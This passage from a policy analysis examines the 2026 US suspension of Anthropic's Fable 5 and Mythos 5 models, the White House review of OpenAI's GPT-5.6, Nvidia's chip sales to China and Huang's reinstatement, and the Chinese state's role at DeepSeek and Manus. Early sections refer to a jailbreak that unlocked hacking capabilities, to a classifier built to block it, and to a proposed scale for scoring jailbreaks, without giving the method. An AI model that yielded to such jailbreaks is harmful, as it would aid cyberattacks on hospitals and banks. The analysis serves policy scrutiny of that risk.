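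Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and was judging only one technique. Officials could reasonably worry about what someone would find next. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would probably eventually discover a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

### Why the ban reached Americans

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, American law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. On the government's theory, a French engineer in Ohio on a temporary visa would cause an export to France by sending Fable 5 a question, even if the answer came from a data centre in Virginia.

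Blocking users by location would have missed foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the ban took effect immediately, so the company cut off access for everyone. Its business customers would have had a similar problem. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns them to look for foreign staff and contractors, and for internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model without anyone logging in.

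The legal basis looks thin. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which is a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The department cited one provision on military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, which seems an odd basis for excluding British civilians. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

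Even if Fable 5 was controlled technology, Commerce needed to show that letting someone use the model counts as a "release" of that technology. A user sees the model's answers but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology alone isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

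The Commerce Department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Some of the technology does get out this way. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rules expressly exclude finished programs.

The ban's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with model weights, since access to weights probably counts as a release. An American developer would struggle to do without these employees. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the ban would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home.

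On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the ban. Anthropic, which had sued the Pentagon in March, complied with the ban within hours and negotiated.

### How access came back

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. The exemption quoted by Tech Policy Press also covered their foreign employees, so no nationality checks were needed. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because its users were few and known. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

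Lutnick tied the decision to several commitments from Anthropic, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes. Anthropic's own account lists four:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
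- It will provide staff and a significant amount of compute for joint research and government testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

The third commitment means that government testers will partly rely on the company they are testing for the machines to do it.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too.

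### What the government asked of OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing the White House its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Fable ban. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the request was due to the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). TechSpot reports that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

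OpenAI started a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Sam Altman had planned to release it to everyone. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but its executives couldn't say how the White House made its choices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

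Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this as a "green light" from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. That is formally correct, because OpenAI received a request and could have refused. But the government made the request while it was keeping a competitor's best models off the market. Lutnick, whose department had issued that ban, discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman two days before the preview.

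OpenAI might have agreed without the implicit threat, since it was already cooperating and a two-week delay did it relatively little harm. But the company argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

### Users abroad

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. British users lost access to the model three days after they got it. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called the ban "cartoonish" because the same administration was willing to export advanced AI chips to China.

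Americans lost access to Fable 5 too, so in practice the ban at first treated everyone alike. Foreigners were at a disadvantage once access began to return. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. OpenAI expected to add some international customers to its preview a week after the preview began.

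The longer-term problem for other countries is their dependence on American AI. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, asked The Economist whether a country's factories would still run if America cut it off from models and data centres. The magazine thinks a state-backed attempt to match the American frontier would fail, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. It recommends that countries build local data centres, which could run open-weight models in an emergency, and become big customers of American AI companies. Those companies would then have a reason to lobby their government against restrictions that hurt foreign buyers.

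### The unpublished review procedure

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. The administration doesn't plan to publish it, but people briefed on the meetings described its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. The government has 30 days to review a model before release. During that time, the developer must restrict its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Open models are exempt. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), though Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review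 for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted a week later that the White House had announced no agreements.

A 30-day wait is long for a company that can expect to lead the market for a few months at most. But if every close competitor waits equally long, none falls behind the others, and the review gives them one less reason to skimp on testing. Developers of open models, including Chinese ones, don't have to wait.

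*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only, because companies know what happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could secretly delay one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. It says the Fable ban may have been legitimate, and recommends that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

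The licensing clause in Trump's June order means only that one section of the order doesn't create a licensing power. Commerce relied on older export law for the ban, so the order wouldn't protect a company from another export directive. The think tank therefore goes too far in seeing the ban as a stark contradiction of the order, as did the White House official who told Axios that the order bars any mandatory clearance.

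### Hassabis's regulator

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement to The Economist: a hybrid public-private regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private non-profit that oversees American brokers. The authority's member firms fund it, and it writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a federal commission. An AI version could offer the salaries needed to hire people who understand frontier models, and could change its rules faster than Congress can change the law. Hassabis thinks other countries would sign up if America went first.

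Such a body could have assessed the Amazon report against a known standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed one that would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability and range of attacks. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because it was an ordinary request. Officials will need a rule for combining the scores before they can use the scale to decide whether to act.

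The weakness of the proposal is that the largest companies would pay for the regulator and supply much of its expertise, so they could favour rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Supervision by a public body reduces that danger if the supervisors have enough expertise of their own to disagree.

### Public power against private power

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the China specialists Wang and Gewirtz argued that the competition between governments and ambitious companies is becoming more acute than the one between America and China. They compared Anthropic's treatment with that of Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, who criticised Chinese regulators in 2020, just before his company Ant Group was due to go public. The authorities then cancelled the flotation, and Alibaba has since lost around two thirds of its market value. Wang and Gewirtz expected America to do less damage to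 its companies, and Anthropic's flotation in November supports that expectation so far.

The summer's events support part of their argument, since the US government stopped two leading American companies from selling models they had finished. But "competition" suggests a more equal contest than this was, because both companies gave way immediately. The companies' aims also overlapped with the government's. Anthropic agrees that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the secrecy, the weak evidence and the lack of a process set by law.

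The security case for acting quickly is strong when officials have just learned of a jailbreak and can't yet tell how serious it is. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) presents an export lawyer's view that the government should stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later. Anthropic can switch a closed model back on, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. This justifies a pause of several days, but it's a weaker justification for one of almost three weeks. It's also a weaker justification for a rule based on nationality, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

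The request to OpenAI fits the security explanation better. It came before the release, depended on what the model could do, and went to a company on good terms with the administration. It also counts against the theory that Commerce acted only to punish Anthropic. However, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June even though it reproduced the results in the Amazon report.

Washington shut out its allies and delayed two of its own leading companies while Chinese models stayed available. Rivalry with China alone would explain keeping the best American AI away from Chinese spies, but not these measures. Marcus thought the ban made little sense for a government determined to stay ahead of China. When the Commerce Department began to relax the ban, a spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI".

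## Nvidia and the sale of AI chips to China

The Commerce Department approved the sale of more than 879,000 advanced AI chips to China in the six months before it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD make the chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

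Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese customers, and many American politicians want to stop it. A model that includes only the United States and China predicts that America will keep its best chips from its rival. That prediction fits the export controls America introduced in 2022, but it fits much less well after April 2025, when Washington changed its position several times and Beijing ended up turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

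### From a ban to a 15 percent share

The US government widened its first chip restrictions in October 2022. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* describes how it tightened them a year later to cover chips designed to fall just below the limits. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip with less computing power than those it sold elsewhere.

In April 2025 the Trump administration also began requiring a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia expected this to cost $5.5 billion, according to The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. Greenbot's *U.S. clears Nvidia to resume AI chip shipments to China* reports that the company eventually wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold stock. Chinese customers had recently brought in $17 billion in a year, or 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

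Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, lobbied Trump in person, and in July the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. "I don't think I changed his mind," Huang told reporters. He attributed the decision to trade talks between the two governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked it to trade. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he said, meaning that China would ship more rare earth materials in return.

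A swap of chips for rare earths is consistent with a two-country model. But both men had reason to play down the lobbying, and Washington could have offered Beijing something else, such as lower tariffs. Beijing's control of rare earths probably explains why Washington made a concession, and Huang's lobbying may help explain why the concession was on chips.

In return for its victory, Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the U.S. government 15 percent of its revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

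### What a revenue share does to a regulator

Officials who license exports are supposed to judge whether a sale would harm national security. Suppose Nvidia wants to sell $10 billion of chips to China and officials think the sale would do $1 billion of harm (both numbers are invented). The officials ignore Nvidia's profit and count only what the government gains or loses.

| Government's share | Payment to the government | Security harm | Balance |
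|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 15 percent | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 25 percent | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | +$1.5 billion |

Officials who would have refused the sale now have a reason to approve it, although the chips and the buyers are the same. At 15 percent, the payment is $1.5 billion, so approval looks worthwhile to them whenever they estimate the harm at less than that. The harm, unlike the payment, is uncertain, so it is tempting to underestimate it. The payment also grows with the sale, so the government gains from higher volumes, which licences are supposed to limit.

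One could defend the payment as a tax on a harmful activity, because Chinese companies can afford fewer chips if it raises the price. But a tax of that kind should rise with the harm, and this one is 15 percent whether the buyer runs an online shop or supplies the army.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Even 25 percent of that would be $600 million, a tiny part of the federal budget. The payment may have mattered more politically, because it let Trump present the sales as a gain for the country. It may also have made it harder for the United States to ask allies to give up sales for the sake of security, since it was taking money to allow its own.

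### Washington approves the H200 and Beijing turns it away

In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* estimates that the H200 has roughly twice the performance of the H20. Huang had also pushed for permission to sell Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer. The administration didn't approve that request, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

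In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 applications and began to judge them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Shipments to China could be at most half as large as shipments to American customers for use at home.
- Exports couldn't reduce the production capacity available to those American customers.
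- The Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.
- A third party had to test the chips in the United States.
- The government charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China.

The detour through America may have had a legal purpose too, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

Many in Congress opposed the sales. That same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to ban exports of the most powerful chips to countries of concern and let Congress block individual licences. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the bill. Congress had already dropped a plan Nvidia opposed, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. Nvidia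 therefore got most of what it wanted from Washington, despite opposition from both parties on the committee.

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

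But few of the chips reached them. The licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and testimony in July 2026 described H200 exports as "minimal". Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

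These figures roughly fit Nvidia's accounts. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers. If each had received 10,000 chips, the $2.4 billion of sales would come to $24,000 a chip, close to the price of an H200.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of that generation to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. The company was under heavy scrutiny over its Chinese business, and the US government had issued a new chip rule the day before. Nvidia also had little to lose, since these sales made up only about 2 percent of its revenue. China had largely refused to accept the chips before the halt, according to a Georgetown researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

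### The rule on rented chips

Export controls had applied to shipments, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in another country. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

The rule of 16 November closed much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, if the data centre starts to use them for such customers.

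The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same department had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent months earlier.

Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because the US government considers the risk of smuggling higher there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

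Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but this time it lost. The Commerce Department issued the rule but described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That suggests Nvidia's opponents won by moving the decision away from the department that had been approving its sales. The scandal around Huang can at most have sped up the rule, because Chinese companies already expected it on the day he resigned and were hurrying to secure capacity abroad.

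The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that the rule would make no difference to total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for chips. If she's right, controls cost Nvidia much less than it implied in its lobbying, and renting a new chip to a Chinese company makes another customer wait longer.

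### Dependence or scarcity

Huang argues that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will stay tied to American technology. If America cuts them off, he says, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips and then compete with Nvidia elsewhere. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, had defended the H200 sales in similar terms.

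The best evidence for this argument is that Beijing held back the H200, which it wouldn't have done if it saw no danger in relying on Nvidia. But that decision also shows the argument's main weakness, because America can't keep China dependent on chips that China refuses to import. American policy made reliance on Nvidia look even riskier. When Trump reversed the H20 ban in 2025, the founder of a Chinese specialist website predicted that companies would keep working on domestic chips because they couldn't tell how long the sales would be allowed (News 9, *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light*, 2025).

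The case against selling is that Chinese AI companies lack advanced chips more than anything else. They have capable researchers and their models are often competitive, but China has far less computing power for AI than America. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Like any Chinese executive, he has an interest in discouraging controls, but claiming that the rule didn't hurt would usually serve that interest better.

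Smuggling is further evidence of scarcity, since buyers wouldn't take the risk for chips they could easily replace at home. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. A study described in The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The evidence is indirect, though it agrees with earlier claims by American officials, and it doesn't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

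The evidence for scarcity is stronger, but it doesn't settle the argument because the two sides are thinking about different periods. Withholding chips slows Chinese developers now but later brings more customers to Huawei, whose chips DeepSeek already uses. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, should accept that later gain for Huawei, while someone who expects a long commercial contest has more reason to agree with Huang. Selling chips one year and banning them the next is hard to defend on either view, since it supplies Chinese companies while giving them a reason to stop relying on Nvidia.

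### American companies on both sides

Anthropic supports controls on chip sales to China, even though Nvidia is one of its investors and suppliers. It has a commercial reason to support them as well as a security one, because Chinese models compete with Claude and chips that aren't sold to China may be available to American buyers. Nvidia, by contrast, earns money from developers in both countries.

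Nvidia and Anthropic also disagree about open-weight models. Huang organised support for a letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on them. Microsoft, Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it, but Anthropic declined. Business Standard's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in US* reports that Dario Amodei thought increasingly capable open models could help people develop biological weapons. Open models are good for Nvidia because anyone who runs one needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and would lose customers to free ones.

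A phrase like "the American position" obscures a commercial dispute. Huang told senators that "America must win the global AI competition", and his opponents in Congress want America to win too. That shared goal didn't settle whether to sell the H200, but it led each side to present its policy as the patriotic one. This included companies that would have wanted the same policy even if China had no AI industry.

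### Eleven days without Huang

From late October 2026, news reports linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, and American authorities are investigating whether it passed chips on to Chinese companies. American officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and the Chinese government denies trying to spy on Jensen Huang.

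Jensen Huang acknowledges "serious mistakes" in his personal life. He testified that he gave Alice Huang no confidential information and didn't believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. IBTimes UK's *Trump and JD Vance Lobbied NVIDIA to Reinstate Jensen Huang* notes that nobody has publicly established that she had intelligence links or that Nvidia's information reached China. The security question is whether the relationship gave China access to Nvidia's secrets or chips.

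He resigned on 12 November, after further reports about his private life. WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

- 13 November: A "Stand with Jensen" petition began. Current and former staff, investors and Elon Musk signed it. It asked the board to bring Huang back while an independent investigation went on.
- 16 November: Trump remarked that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned.
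- 17 November: Huang offered to come back. Harvey Jones, the new chairman, replied that the board had accepted his resignation unanimously and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO".
- 21–22 November: Trump publicly urged the board to rehire him. He and Vice President JD Vance also intervened privately.
- 23 November: The board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He has an obvious interest in taking credit, but the timing supports him, because the board had turned Huang down when the petition was already four days old. In its announcement, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row*, the board said that talks with Huang had satisfied it about his candour, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no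 security risk.

Investors seem to have wanted him back too. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays a report that Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent before trading opened that Monday. If the board expected such a rise, it had a strong reason to change its mind once the government gave it a justification. So it's impossible to know whether Trump persuaded the directors or made it safe for them to do what shareholders and many staff were asking for.

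OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because staff threatened to leave and Microsoft had jobs for them, whereas the Nvidia petition was only a request. The administration, which issues licences Nvidia needs, could offer the company an assurance that no investor or employee could give. It therefore had a say in who runs Nvidia, although it owned no shares.

The administration wanted Huang reinstated because Trump and Vance thought only he could protect American open-weight models, a field that Chinese companies lead, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement*, The Standard). On this account, the administration was treating Nvidia as a national champion. Rivalry with China was an argument both for removing Huang, who may have been a target of Chinese intelligence, and for bringing him back.

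### The inquiries

The government's assurance may not have meant much. Trump wrote that, according to the attorney general, officials had nothing to show that Huang had broken the law. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang told House members on 1 December that federal investigators hadn't questioned anyone at Nvidia about his situation. Two Republican senators also questioned the board's decision, and one of them, John Curtis, asked which officials had advised it and what they had said.

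Huang changed his position on smuggling. In November 2025 he claimed that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* describes senators repeatedly putting that remark to him. On 3 December 2026 he told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also reports that Huang disclosed that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job.

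Nvidia also gave ground on policy. It had opposed a bill to require location checks on advanced chips, but on 30 November it announced that some overseas data centres would have to use Nvidia's own tracking tool. It also said it now supported legislation to give the new rule on remote access explicit legal authority. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes these changes. Huang got his job back, but his critics in Congress had won several concessions on export controls before passing any law.

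The congressional inquiries also cover the administration. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, asked in her opening statement how Huang had put security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that", according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026). Two days earlier, Huang had told House members that the administration sought $25 million from him for Trump's White House ballroom, and that he was honoured to contribute. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) reports that Meeks pressed him about donating while the Commerce Department was approving his chip sales. Nobody has shown that the donation affected a licence, but it raises the same concern as the revenue share, because the government was asking for money from a company whose sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

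Nvidia has also been accused of intervening in the Megaspeed case. *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce Department investigators in August 2025 and told them he had Kessler's permission. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that the case later moved to the Justice Department and that no charges had been made public by 1 December. In late November the government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which blocks shipments to it. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

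California's attorney general has subpoenaed Nvidia, and the board's own investigation continues. Lutnick is due to give the Senate committee an interview on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Meeks, who is in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, plans to question Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the sales.

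## DeepSeek, Manus and the Chinese state

Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips against the wishes of the Chinese companies that had ordered them. A model that treats China as one player leaves out that disagreement, but it could still be roughly right if the state normally decides what Chinese AI companies do.

The histories of DeepSeek and Manus suggest how much the Chinese state decides. DeepSeek took state money only after it became world-famous. Manus left China, sold itself to Meta and then had to undo the sale.

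### DeepSeek's first years

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. He long refused outside capital, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. There is no public evidence that the state funded or directed the company in this period.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 because its V3 and R1 models performed nearly as well as the best American models and cost much less. On 20 January, the day R1 came out, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Officials must have invited him before the release, so they had noticed DeepSeek slightly earlier than most of the world. In February he joined other entrepreneurs at a meeting held by President Xi Jinping.

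DeepSeek has since moved closer to one of Beijing's main goals, ending dependence on American chips. In April 2026 it released V4, an open-weight model that runs on Huawei's processors, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. It is also building a programming environment for those processors, the Austrian magazine trend reports in *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung*. Such software may help Huawei more than any single model, since developers stay with Nvidia partly for its software.

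But DeepSeek still uses Nvidia chips for its most complex training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. It also has a good business reason to work with Huawei. American law keeps Nvidia's B300 chips out of China, and between July and October 2026 the Chinese price of a server with eight of them rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. At such prices, a company would look for another supplier even if no official had asked it to.

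### The 2026 investment

By spring 2026, High-Flyer's money was no longer enough for DeepSeek, which wanted more computing power and better employee benefits. It raised money from outsiders twice within six months.

| | First round (completed in June) | Second round (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Valuation | About 350 billion yuan, including the new money | About 500 billion yuan, before the new money |
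| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| All state investors | 2 percent of the total | 27 percent of the total |

The figures for the second round come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology site 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises.

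The national AI fund is a guidance fund, a state investment fund meant to steer capital into industries that officials favour. It started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third of China's big semiconductor funds, according to The Wire China. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang himself was the largest backer of DeepSeek's first round, with about 20 billion yuan. Many people had expected one of the semiconductor funds to lead the round.

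He also set unusual terms for everyone else. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 傳獲超過500億人民幣* reports that first-round investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes, can't expect board seats and can't sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists its shares sooner. In return, they see financial information early and get the first chance to invest in later rounds. The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly, can vote them and may sell at any time.

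The company register supports most of this. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), the partnership holds 8.52 percent of DeepSeek and the national fund 0.28 percent. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, those two stakes would have cost about 31 billion. Outside investors own nearly all of the partnership, so Liang's 20 billion doesn't appear in the new shares. Either he invested it some other way or the reports of it are wrong.

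A 0.28 percent vote can't decide anything in a company that Liang controls. The fund may have been exempted simply because it would be awkward for a Chinese founder to refuse the state a vote. Officials who want something from DeepSeek have much stronger means than a shareholder vote.

State investors took a much larger part in the second round. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed investment banks each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. If everyone bought new shares at the reported valuation, state investors now own about 5 percent of the company. It isn't publicly known whether the new investors have voting rights.

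This count leaves out state money invested through other funds. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) lists more than twenty publicly traded companies with indirect stakes, including a toll-road operator, and several large banks that hold theirs through a national environmental fund. Some of these companies belong to the state or to local governments. Like the other investors, they probably bought in because DeepSeek looked like a good investment.

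DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round while still raising it, partly because of the rising price of Nvidia servers. The whole 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 44,000 B300 chips at the October price, compared with about 56,000 at the July price.

### Meta buys Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with many steps, such as researching a market or writing software. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025.

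Two months later, Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that it then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore. US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies were a major reason for the move. The Turkish newspaper Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* adds that leaving China gave Manus access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

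Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. Chinese regulators started examining the deal in January and in March barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, announced that it had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it.

The state-run Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that the decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment for national-security risks. These reviews normally concern foreigners buying businesses in China, but here an American company had bought a Singaporean one. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that China treats technology developed on its soil by Chinese teams as a domestic asset, wherever the owner is registered.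 Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, adds that investigators were also looking for breaches of export-control and technology-transfer laws.

The commission never published detailed reasons, and accounts differ on how much of Manus was still in China when Meta bought it. IBTimes UK relays a report that its developers were in Beijing and Wuhan, while Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell'acquisizione* says most employees were in Singapore by then. If Key4biz is right, Beijing was claiming authority over a company because it began in China. The US Commerce Department made a similarly broad claim less than two months later, when it treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export.

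### How Beijing got its way

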